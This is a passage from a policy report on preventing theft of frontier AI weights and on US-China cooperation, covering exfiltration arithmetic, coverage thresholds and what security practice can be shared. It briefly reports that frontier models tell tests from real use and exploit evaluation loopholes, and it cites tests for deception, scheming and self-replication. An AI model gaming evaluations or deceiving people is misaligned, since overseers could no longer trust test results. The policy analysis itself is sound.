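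Much less is known about Chinese developers. None of the twelve policies METR compared is from a Chinese company. Several leading Chinese developers publish their best models' weights, so they need to keep those weights secret only until release and may have less reason to build strong defences. If one of them decided to keep a dangerous model closed, it would need defences it might never have built. RAND also warned that securing weights is significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. It did not name China, but the warning plausibly applies there.

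### Thefts, leaks and unauthorised access so far

Most of the known incidents at leading AI companies did not involve weights. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of how its AI systems were designed. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* recounts both cases and describes neither as a theft of weights.

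The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked in spring 2026. Lohn noted that it contained a routine for spoiling models meant to copy the product. Such code can help a competitor, and perhaps an attacker looking for flaws, but nobody can run Claude with it.

In April 2026 an unauthorised group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the group used an outside contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched the model's limited release. There is no indication that the group took the weights, which would have been more serious because a developer can withdraw access but cannot recall stolen weights. The incident is still worrying because Anthropic had deliberately limited who could use Mythos and the limit failed. A thief who wanted the weights might also start with a contractor.

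The main known leaks of model weights are the Meta and Mistral cases that RAND counted, and both models were far less capable than today's best. There seems to be no public record of a criminal or terrorist group breaking into a leading developer and stealing a closed model's weights.

The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. A developer may not notice a theft, and RAND's national security experts said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But criminals have more trouble than spies keeping a theft quiet, because they have to tell someone they have the model if they want to sell it or extort money from its developer. The lack of known cases is therefore somewhat more reassuring about criminals than about states.

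### Copying and running a one-terabyte model

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A thief with a connection of one gigabit (one billion bits) a second could copy it in 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and 13 minutes, which is short enough to start after most of the staff have gone home and finish the same evening.

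A limit on outgoing data makes the theft much slower. The lower speeds below are illustrations, not the actual limits of any company.

| Speed at which data can leave | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

At the slower speeds, the security team has days or months to notice the theft. But a company can't set the limit below what it needs to send answers to its customers. A cluster of computers that produces a million word fragments a second, at about four bytes each, sends out four megabytes of text a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would copy the terabyte in just under three days. Copying would take longer if the thief left room for customers' answers, and customers would soon complain if their answers didn't get through.

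RAND's experts disagreed strongly about limits on outgoing network traffic. Some thought them extremely useful and possible without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, a limit works best on machines that store weights without serving customers, because almost nothing needs to leave them. Limits on network traffic would not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

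To run the stolen model at a useful speed, the new owner has to fit all the weights into the memory of specialised AI chips. One common chip, Nvidia's H200, has 141 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough for the terabyte of weights and leaves 128 gigabytes for the work in progress. Rental prices vary widely and change often, but $3 an hour for each chip is a reasonable assumption. The server then costs $24 an hour, or about $17,000 for 30 days and $210,000 for a year. A group that wanted to run many tasks at once would need more servers, and its costs would rise in proportion.

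Under RAND's budgets, an amateur with $1,000 could rent the server for about 42 hours, a lone professional with $10,000 for about 17 days, and a crime syndicate with $1 million for more than four years. The SamSam gang's reported earnings would have paid for 28 years. Even 42 hours could be enough for a serious cyberattack. One of the two OpenAI models that solved AISI's Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours in its median run, and renting the server for that long would cost about $370.

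The best models may be much larger. A five-terabyte model would need at least five of these servers, which would cost about $1.05 million a year. A lone professional could afford only three and a half days of use, and a syndicate would spend its million dollars in just under a year. Some small groups therefore couldn't afford to run larger models for long, though a successful ransomware gang or a well-funded terrorist organisation probably could.

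Running stolen weights takes engineering skill as well as money. Someone has to know or deduce the model's architecture and then get the model running across several chips. A well-funded terrorist group might have more trouble finding an engineer than paying for a server. But it could hire one, or wait for another thief to publish the weights with working instructions.

### Whether AI puts theft within reach of weaker groups

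RAND's classes date from 2024, when skilled people did most of the difficult work in a break-in. Nevo, who led RAND's study, now expects AI models to give less-resourced attackers increasing power. If he is right, a lone professional may soon be able to do what once took a gang of ten, and a gang may be able to do some of what once took an intelligence agency. That would be a serious problem for companies at SL3, because RAND designed that level to stop gangs of this kind but not intelligence agencies.

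The best evidence for this concerns software flaws. RAND treated a large supply of flaws unknown to the software's makers as an advantage of states, which is partly why it called for four independent layers of security at SL4, compared with two at SL3. AI models can now find such flaws. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could attack a browser through known flaws, the model found two unknown ones and used them as well. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says it is clear that the best AI agents can carry out complex cyber tasks without help.

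In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved. The agents had the use of OpenAI's computers, so the incident is better evidence of what AI can do than of what a poorly funded group could do with it.

AI also makes it easier to keep trying. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models, each with its own job, in attacks on real targets. The techniques were ordinary, but the models could try many of them. Lohn worries that an attacker that never stops probing is more likely to find a way through every layer of a target's defences. RAND's estimates, by contrast, are for a single operation. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, a hundred attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success.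 Attempts on the same company aren't independent, because a defence that stops one will often stop the next, so the true figure would be lower than 63 percent but still higher than 1 percent.

This probably does not make a gang the equal of an intelligence agency. An agency can intercept communications, operate under legal cover and use access built up over decades, and no AI model gives a gang those things. AI also helps less with bribing an employee or entering a guarded building than with finding a flaw in software. In April 2026 Lohn judged that AI's boost to China's ability to break into systems was "more hypothetical than realized". Test results since then are stronger, but the attacks British officials have seen outside the laboratory still mostly exploit old weaknesses.

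A weak group also lacks the best tool for stealing a frontier model, which would be another frontier model without its safeguards. It would have to get past the safeguards on a commercial model or use an open-weight model. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Lohn estimates that Chinese models are about half a year behind the leading American ones. During that half-year, a developer can use its newest model to search its own systems for flaws that the group's older model might find later.

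This head start helps only if the developer fixes what it finds. Lohn argues that installing a fix is harder than writing one, because some systems can't easily stop for an update and updates sometimes crash them. Attackers can also study a published fix to learn what was wrong, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it, and AI shortens the time this takes. A frontier AI company should be able to update its own servers faster than a hospital or a power company, but it relies on suppliers and contractors who may be slower.

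On present evidence, AI has made the early stages of a theft easier, and it probably gives a skilled gang more chances to succeed. Nobody has shown that it lets an unskilled group steal a well-guarded model from start to finish. Insiders and experienced criminals are still the most plausible non-state thieves. If the leading companies really are at about SL3, they have little margin against a gang even somewhat more capable than the kind RAND described in 2024.

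## Deciding which models an agreement should cover

Strong protection costs money and gets in the way of the people who work on a model, so no developer will give it to every model it has trained, and most models don't need it. An agreement against theft therefore has to say which models it covers. Negotiators could define them by what they can do, by the computing power used to train them, or by name. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on a definition, but developers and the Chinese government already use thresholds of these kinds for other purposes.

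### Capability, computing power or a list

Measured capability is the criterion closest to the actual worry. If the fear is that a gang will use a stolen model to break into a hospital's network, testers can have the model attack a simulated one. But they need a finished or nearly finished model, and by then the weights are already worth stealing. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, since better tools or more attempts can bring out abilities that a quick test misses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, and the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote the framework together.

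Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would take 289 days to perform 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and 100,000 such chips would take 29 days. Data centres of that size are hard to hide, so two governments that distrust each other could agree on a computing threshold without testing any models.

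The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with a quarter as many, and the new model would fall below the threshold. Distillation is a bigger loophole, because a model trained to imitate another gains some of its abilities without repeating all of its training.

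A list of named models is the quickest to write. It could start with Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, and the two governments would not have to agree on tests. But it would be out of date within months, and it could include an unreleased model only if the developer told the other country it existed. Each government would also be tempted to fill the list with the other's models.

China's draft export rules mix these approaches. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed requiring an export licence for the core technology of the most advanced AI models, including their weights. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, models with at least 2 trillion parameters, and models that rank in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of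 export. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Beijing law firm, reads these as alternatives, so a model that meets any one of them is covered. It also notes that the draft covers key checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. A theft agreement should probably cover checkpoints too, because a nearly finished model may be almost as useful to a thief as the final one.

The size test would not affect the two countries equally. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a Bloomberg report, names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as large enough to meet it. According to Hugging Face figures in 世界新聞網's *超越Meta、谷歌 阿里千問半年下載30億次 全球排名第一*, the largest American open-weight model of the first seven months of 2026 had 561 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one had 2.78 trillion. A two-trillion-parameter threshold would therefore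 have covered no American open-weight model from that period.

Under the top-ten test, the list of covered models changes automatically with the ranking, but somebody has to maintain the ranking. The test also depends on a model's position relative to others, so a model could fall to eleventh place without becoming any less dangerous. According to Bloomberg's account of the draft, the measures used for the ranking include usage and safety, neither of which would matter to a thief.

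A workable agreement would probably combine two of the approaches. It could use a computing-power threshold to determine which models developers have to test, and the test results to determine which of those need the strongest protection afterwards. Developers would guard every model above the threshold until the tests were finished.

Export rules don't require companies to secure their servers, and thieves can ignore licensing requirements. The draft is still the closest China has come to officially stating which weights matter. The Commerce Ministry told reporters that some of the listed technologies, such as AI-driven generation of malicious code, could endanger China and other countries if non-state actors got them, according to answers reproduced by the Chinese technology site IT之家. It also called for dialogue with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading or escaping control.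 These answers are much closer to what Bessent said in May than anything in China's announcement after the Beijing summit.

### Thresholds in use

Most American developers define their thresholds by capability, as OpenAI does with its Critical level for cyberattack and Anthropic with its CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Developers began publishing such policies in 2023, according to METR. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) sorts the behaviour the company tests into three groups: abuse potential, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks; worrying tendencies, such as deceiving the user; and, most important for theft, abilities with both good and bad uses, such as hacking.

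The best-known Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory updated to version 2.0 in July 2026. It sets red lines, which are outcomes nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings. A model falls into a green, yellow or red zone depending on which lines it crosses. Evaluators judge the risk by looking at the setting in which the model will run, who might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible.

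An agreement should judge a closed model as though its weights were already public, because theft would put them outside the company's control. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is a companion to the Shanghai one, want a lower threshold for an open-weight model than for one on a company's own servers. They would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could make it do after retraining it, even if the published version refuses to help. They are writing about publication, but the same reasoning applies to theft.

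| Threshold | What it measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack | Ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, or carry out new attacks, without human help | Stronger safeguards and limits on access |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's zones | Ability, setting and likely sources of harm | Yellow: more safeguards and authorisation. Red: limits on development and deployment |
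| Concordia AI and Z.AI's zones for open-weight models | The worst that others could do with the weights after altering them | Yellow: restricted or staged release. Red: no release until the developer has reassessed the risk |
| China's draft export rules | Computing power, size or global rank | A licence, automatic in some cases |

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical level, and released it with restrictions. The Shanghai framework might have led to a different decision, depending on whether Astra had crossed one of the framework's red lines. An agreement on preventing theft need not resolve such differences over release, because a company has to guard a dangerous model whether or not it sells access to it.

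The first three rows of the table are voluntary, and publishing a policy does not make a company safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) listed policies for five American developers and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Yet the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, one of the five, as well as to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

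### What the two countries' tests measure

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports July 2025 tests of 18 language models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the lower yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most also stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, crossed it. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), adds that the laboratory identified biological and chemical risks in most of the models.

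The cyberattack result applies to models from mid-2025. Nine months later, Mythos completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a February update, used more complex cyber scenarios and tested ways to reduce the risks. It covered five areas instead of seven, leaving out collusion and, more importantly here, biology and chemistry.

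The two countries' tests overlap most on cyberattack, which developers and government testers in the United States and the Shanghai laboratory all measure. Both countries also test for deception and biological risks. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

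But two tests of cyberattack ability may not measure the same thing. A model might solve short hacking puzzles but fail to navigate a large network, so it could look dangerous on one country's test and harmless on the other's. Negotiators would need common tasks, or at least results for the same models on both countries' tests. China has several sets of tests, including *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which was developed mainly at research institutes in Beijing.

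Some government tests have little to do with theft. Chinese regulators have traditionally focused on whether a model produces politically unwelcome text. American government research, according to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, found that standard jailbreaks drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for comparable American models. That is a good reason to worry about DeepSeek's safeguards, but it is very little evidence of which country's weights would be more dangerous if stolen, because a thief can strip the safeguards from either country's models.

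It is more useful to test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests, as Britain and the United States did when they assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability. A leading Chinese think tank affiliated with the government tested 15 open-weight coding models for misuse and other risks, as Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper note in The Wire China.

### Fixed red lines or levels that move

Even with a good test, the two countries would have to decide where to set the threshold and whether it can change. Liu Chong of the state-linked China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations favours adjusting the level of response to the risk rather than setting fixed red lines.

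Recent experience gives this view some support. If governments had made solving AISI's Zero Energy network a permanent red line, they would have had to restrict the two OpenAI models that solved it or abandon the line within months of drawing it. A model can also become less dangerous once companies have repaired the flaws it can find, so Tse and colleagues let the threshold depend partly on how well society can withstand an attack.

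Moving levels would also fit existing practice in both countries. Chinese authorities are extending their four-phase emergency system (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that the system's first two phases closely match AI developers' safety policies, under which test results trigger measures planned in advance.

The objection is that it is harder to hold a government to levels that can change. Suppose thieves steal a Chinese model a week after Beijing has moved it to a lower level. Beijing could argue that Chinese banks had become better protected, so the model no longer needed the strongest security. Washington could make the same excuse for an American company, and neither government could easily check the other's claim. With a fixed line, each could at least show that the other had broken its promise.

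For theft, the objection seems stronger than the case for flexibility, because the work of guarding a file changes little from year to year. As a compromise, either government could raise a model's level on its own, but both would have to agree to lower it.

### If an open-weight model catches up

Even if the two countries choose the right models and nobody steals them, Moonshot or DeepSeek could publish a model that is just as good at hacking a few months later, and any criminal group could download it for free. The agreement would then have delayed these groups by only a few months. This is the most serious objection to such an agreement, and its strength depends on how long the delay is.

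Epoch AI and Lohn put Chinese models roughly six to seven months behind American ones. Loke and Casper put open-weight models "a few months" behind closed ones. The two comparisons are similar in practice, because Chinese laboratories released the largest and most capable open-weight models in almost every month covered by Hugging Face's 2026 figures. These estimates average over general ability, so they may be wrong for cyberattack, where the gap could be longer or shorter. A reasonable range is four to seven months.

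The delay gives defenders time to repair flaws before criminals can exploit them. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders learn of them on the day it is released and repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. About 410 would still be open to attack after four months, and about 210 after seven. If the open-weight model arrives after seven months instead of four, criminals will have about half as many flaws to exploit.

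The repair rate is made up, and real rates vary enormously. A bank with a large security staff might finish its repairs in weeks. The flaw behind the LastPass breach had gone unfixed for more than two years, so neither four months nor seven would have helped.

The delay can also be measured in attacks. Suppose a thief rented the $24-an-hour server from the one-terabyte example and ran one attack after another, each lasting 15.4 hours, the median length of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. The thief could run about 190 attacks in four months for about $70,000, or 330 in seven months for about $123,000. Many would fail, and some would happen later anyway with an open-weight model. But guarding the weights would prevent them when the fewest targets had repaired their systems.

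### Replies to the objection

The published lag understates a thief's head start because it is measured between release dates. If someone steals a model when the developer finishes it, three months before release, the thief has seven to ten months before an open-weight equivalent appears, instead of four to seven. Some models stay in limited use for longer, as Mythos Preview did. A newer closed model will also normally exist by the time the open-weight equivalent arrives, so protecting model weights keeps the latest few months of progress from criminals, though it can't keep any one ability from them forever.

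A four-month delay helps only if defenders use it to make repairs. The US Treasury's help for banks after Mythos appeared is an example of this work. If a developer guarded its weights perfectly but gave no outside defender early access to the model, its customers could do little with the extra months.

A third reply is that developers can build safeguards into the models they publish. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a weak safeguard. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. Methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge did little better, and researchers undid some of the best with as few as ten unrelated training examples.

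Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better than correcting a model after training. Models trained this way resist later attempts to make them harmful much more strongly, with no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. But users can still give the model the missing information when they run it. The method looks more promising for biology than for hacking, because a developer can more easily leave out papers on dangerous pathogens than separate the skill of finding software flaws from the skill of programming.

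A developer can also slow down the release. When Z.AI prepared to publish GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions. It then gave wider access through its own service and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This delay gives defenders more time with the model before criminals have it.

Large open-weight models are expensive to run and modify, which stops some criminals from using them. That won't last long if a professional team removes the safeguards and publishes its version. So the objection is right about any particular model. Once an equally dangerous open-weight model is available, there is little reason to keep guarding the closed one so strictly, and an agreement should let the closed model drop off its list.

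A developer could abuse that rule by arguing that each new open-weight release is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Tse and colleagues warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to limit publication as well as theft.

### Joint rules on open release

Loke and Casper propose that the two countries start with open-weight models. Technical and policy experts from both sides, with advice from leading developers, would meet regularly to share concerns and good practice. They could then write common standards for high-risk open-weight models, and perhaps later agree on red lines for closed models too. Their best argument is that anyone can download an open-weight model and check whether it meets a standard, so neither country has to trust the other's word or let inspectors into its companies.

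But by the time American testers can download a Chinese model and find that it breaks the rules, everyone else can download it too, and nobody can withdraw it. The standards would therefore have to require tests before publication, which would take some trust. Concordia AI and Z.AI have a framework that is a possible starting point. They ask developers to attack their own safeguards before release and measure what the altered model can do. A joint rule could also require developers to publish the results with the weights, so that the other country could repeat the tests after release and catch a developer that had cheated.

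Current American policy favours open-weight models. The government's AI Action Plan endorses them, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up only voluntary evaluations of high-risk frontier models before release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the process "voluntary, contested, and incomplete". This support for open-weight models does not always extend to Chinese ones. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats Chinese AI as a serious national security threat and counts at least seven Chinese developers whose powerful models anyone can download.

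Beijing has not settled its position on restricting Chinese models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi called for open source in his July speech in Shanghai and then, in his next main point, for security and control. The same month, The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) that officials had discussed new export limits at meetings involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly because of concern about Mythos. Chinese policymakers also value open-weight models as a way to reduce the effect of American chip controls, so they have a strong reason not to restrict them much.

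The October draft mostly protects open release. It exempts technology that is already public, and the Commerce Ministry promised automatic licences for companies that want to publish more. This is rather odd from a security point of view, because a Chinese company could need an ordinary licence to give a covered model's weights to one foreign customer, but would almost automatically get permission to publish them to the whole world.

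Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 December. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), citing the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then made open releases and licensed overseas.

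Registration so far involves only paperwork, but it gives the Chinese government notice that a powerful model is about to leave the country, which would be a natural time to ask for a safety test. The American process is voluntary, so the US government may not get such notice. A joint rule could require notice and a test before a developer publishes the weights of a model above an agreed threshold, although neither government has proposed one.

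## Improving security on both sides without giving away secrets

Even if the US and China agreed on which models are dangerous, the companies that built those models would still have to guard them. An American company that has learned to protect its weights could explain its methods to a Chinese one, or vice versa. But the other country's spies might learn from the explanation how to get past the first company's defences. Sharing the methods could also strengthen the other country's AI industry, since a developer that trusts its security can run its best model in more places. And if the methods worked, they would keep out spies from the first company's country as well as criminals.

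Bessent has spoken of a protocol of best practices, but neither government has said whether it would cover protecting model weights. So far, only researchers have proposed ways for the two countries to cooperate on this, and most experience with such cooperation involves nuclear weapons.

### Two tests for a safe subject

In *Topics for track IIs*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Guest and Williams (2024) proposed two tests for what American and Chinese experts can safely discuss. They had unofficial dialogues in mind, but officials could use the same tests. The proliferation test is whether a discussion would spread knowledge of how to build AI that is better at attack, or at tasks with both civilian and military uses. The disclosure test is whether it would reveal, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's AI is.

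Most advice about guarding weights seems to pass the proliferation test, because knowing how to secure a server does not help anyone train a better model. Guest and Williams add the condition that knowing about a measure meant to stop AI from spreading should not make the measure easier to get around. They suggest that detailed information about how companies secure weights might fail this condition. Norms about which research to publish meet it, because a rival who knows the norm still can't read the unpublished research.

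Cryptographers have long followed a similar rule, that a good cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights comes fairly close to this, since a thief who knows about the requirement still has to corrupt or deceive two people. An alarm with a secret threshold is much worse, because a thief who learns the threshold can stay below it.

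Guest and Williams point out that a developer that suddenly strengthens its precautions may be signalling that its models have become much more dangerous. If a security standard applied only to models that tests had shown to have dangerous capabilities, any company that started to follow it would reveal that it had such a model. A standard triggered by computing power would reveal less, because rivals can already estimate the size of a data centre.

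The harm such a disclosure would do is harder to estimate. A rival could attack a weakness it had learned about, or act more boldly once it knew what it faced. It might also race harder to catch up, but Guest and Williams found that formal models give different results on this. In one model, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, while in a later one it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. They consider the ordinary national security worries a stronger reason for caution.

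### What rivals can work on together

Guest and Williams were unsure how much Beijing would care about keeping AI out of other hands. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that Chinese institutions do care in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They compared 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents and found concern about weight theft in both sets. Several Chinese AI laboratories mentioned model theft in an industry report as early as 2021. The Chinese technology company Tencent later described measures to protect weights and to stop leaks by its own staff. A Chinese standards body asked AI providers to keep the systems that train models separate from those that serve customers.

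This is common ground, though not very firm. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and on the American side they relied heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. A Tencent report doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything. Still, an American negotiator who proposed separating training from customer service would be asking for something a Chinese standards body had already requested.

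Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that a subgroup of the official dialogue work on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors. They also recommend talks on technical standards, limited to the safety of commercial products and excluding national security. A standard for guarding model weights falls partly under each, because it covers private companies' servers, which standards bodies ordinarily deal with, but matters for national security. Under their scheme, it would probably go to the government subgroup.

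Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, are more willing to include model weights in standards work. They assess cooperation for four risks: advancing dangerous AI everywhere, helping the rival more than oneself, exposing secrets, and giving the rival an opening for sabotage. They judge shared protocols and verification methods to be safer areas than shared infrastructure or joint model evaluations. Protocols are safer because they consist mostly of what both sides already know.

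Bucknall and colleagues suggest common technical frameworks for securing weights as one possible protocol. These would include joint research on cryptography and ways for outsiders to check a company's security without access to the weights. Like Guest and Williams, they would require each company's specific measures to stay confidential.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious about any technical help. It compares AI safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which protect a driver but may also encourage faster driving. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it both safer and more useful. The commentary therefore favors topics such as risk management and incident reporting. It says Chinese researchers would eventually discover most American methods themselves, but that even a few months' lead could matter, especially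 if AI progress speeds up.

The objection is stronger for the training method than for weight security. Better server security doesn't improve a model's answers. It could still help a Chinese company win customers who worry about theft, but that advantage would be smaller and take longer to appear. For most ways of protecting weights, the disclosure test is harder to pass.

### Applying the tests to particular measures

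The table applies both tests to six measures, and its judgments are inferences from those tests. "Disclosure" includes revealing weaknesses in a country's defences as well as what its models can do.

| Measure | Could it strengthen the rival's AI? | What could it disclose? | What seems safe to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published security standards | Hardly | Little, unless adopting one signals a new capability | The whole text |
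| Staff vetting | No | Who has access, and how to pass the checks | General rules, such as approval by two people |
| Limits on outgoing data | No | Alarm thresholds and the volume of customer traffic | The method, without the numbers |
| Confidential computing | Yes, through chip design | Flaws in the hardware | Public specifications |
| Joint exercises | A little | Attack techniques and habits of response | A paper exercise about an invented company |
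| Mutual inspection | Possibly | Hardware, security systems and their flaws | Answers to a few agreed questions |

Published standards are the easiest to share, but sharing them achieves little by itself because anyone in Beijing can already read them, including the security levels in RAND's 2024 report. A dialogue could give developers a reason to adopt them, such as an assurance that competitors in the other country have to bear the same costs.

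Sharing advice on staff vetting is risky because each government would be advising the organisations most able to plant an insider. If American officials explained what their background checks look for, Chinese intelligence could choose a recruit who would pass. The two governments could more safely discuss how many people need access to weights, because knowing that number would not help a recruit gain access.

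Revealing even one number, such as a limit on outgoing data, can help a thief avoid detection. Suppose an alarm goes off when a server sends out more than 10 megabits a second. A thief who knew the limit could copy a one-terabyte model at 9 megabits a second and finish in a little over ten days without setting off the alarm. Without that knowledge, the thief might try 100 megabits a second and get caught within minutes.

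Confidential computing is the security measure most likely to spread sensitive technology if shared. It uses chips that keep data encrypted in memory during processing and let outsiders verify which software is running. This could protect model weights even from someone who controls the server. But explaining how to build these chips would help China's chip industry, which Washington has spent years trying to hold back. Sharing specifications for connecting the chips to other systems would reveal much less than sharing their design.

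In a realistic joint exercise, one country's hackers would attack a server that the other country's engineers defend, and both teams would learn too much about each other. The two sides could instead discuss an imaginary theft around a table, to find out who has authority to shut down a server or call the police without revealing any real defences.

Inspection is the most intrusive option. Bucknall and colleagues warn that an inspector visiting a data centre to check a claim about its chips could also learn what security systems it uses. Participants in Track II talks expect Beijing to refuse deep inspection of its companies' models. American companies would probably be no more willing to admit Chinese inspectors.

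### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied American decisions about sharing such technology in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Drawing on Ding's study, Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information.

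The United States did not give China or Pakistan the same help. The RAND commentary attributes this partly to the lack of earlier contact between experts, although other circumstances tended to favour sharing. American policymakers also feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which might increase the overall danger. A shared interest in safety was therefore not enough, and help also depended on whether the Americans could explain the technology without giving away secrets, whether the experts knew each other, and what the other country was likely to do with a safer weapon.

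On these considerations, the prospects for AI are mixed. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and by 2017 China had become the most common foreign partner for Americans working on AI safety, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But the people who guard model weights are mostly company security staff, who probably have much less contact with their counterparts in the other country. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, recommend bringing more technical experts into unofficial talks. They want American national laboratories to play a leading part, including through a centre at Sandia, where their report originated.

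The analogy also fails in several places. A nuclear weapon with a good lock stays locked when stolen, but stolen model weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable chips. The closest equivalent would be encrypting the weights so that only approved hardware could open them. Confidential computing could offer roughly this, but it is far more complicated than an early nuclear lock.

Guarding weights also takes continuing work on passwords, software updates and staff access, so handing over a design once would not be enough. Private companies own most of the valuable weights, unlike nuclear weapons, which belong to governments. Good protection for weights is meant to stop people from obtaining them, whereas a lock on a Soviet warhead did not stop American spies from learning about the warhead.

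In a possible parallel to Pakistan's case, a Chinese company with better security might feel able to train a more dangerous model or run it in more places. But it might also be more willing to keep such a model closed instead of publishing it, which would make it harder for criminals to get. Chinese companies currently publish many of their best models, so keeping more of them closed could considerably benefit the United States.

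A more recent precedent involves China directly and concerns theft. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that when nuclear cooperation began, after the political opening of the early 1970s, the Americans were far ahead and the Chinese were eager to learn. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how experts at Stanford worked with Chinese agencies between 2014 and 2020 on subjects including better security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. The two governments also set up a nuclear security centre outside Beijing, which opened about ten years ago, for training and exchanging good practice.

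Officials from the two countries no longer work together there as they once did. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has derailed the official cooperation (NTI 2026). NTI helped hold an unofficial dialogue at the centre in July 2026, one of several since 2018. The two countries have cooperated against theft by terrorists even with one side well ahead, but that cooperation suffered when relations worsened, despite the centre and a record of useful work.

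### Protection that stops criminals but not spies

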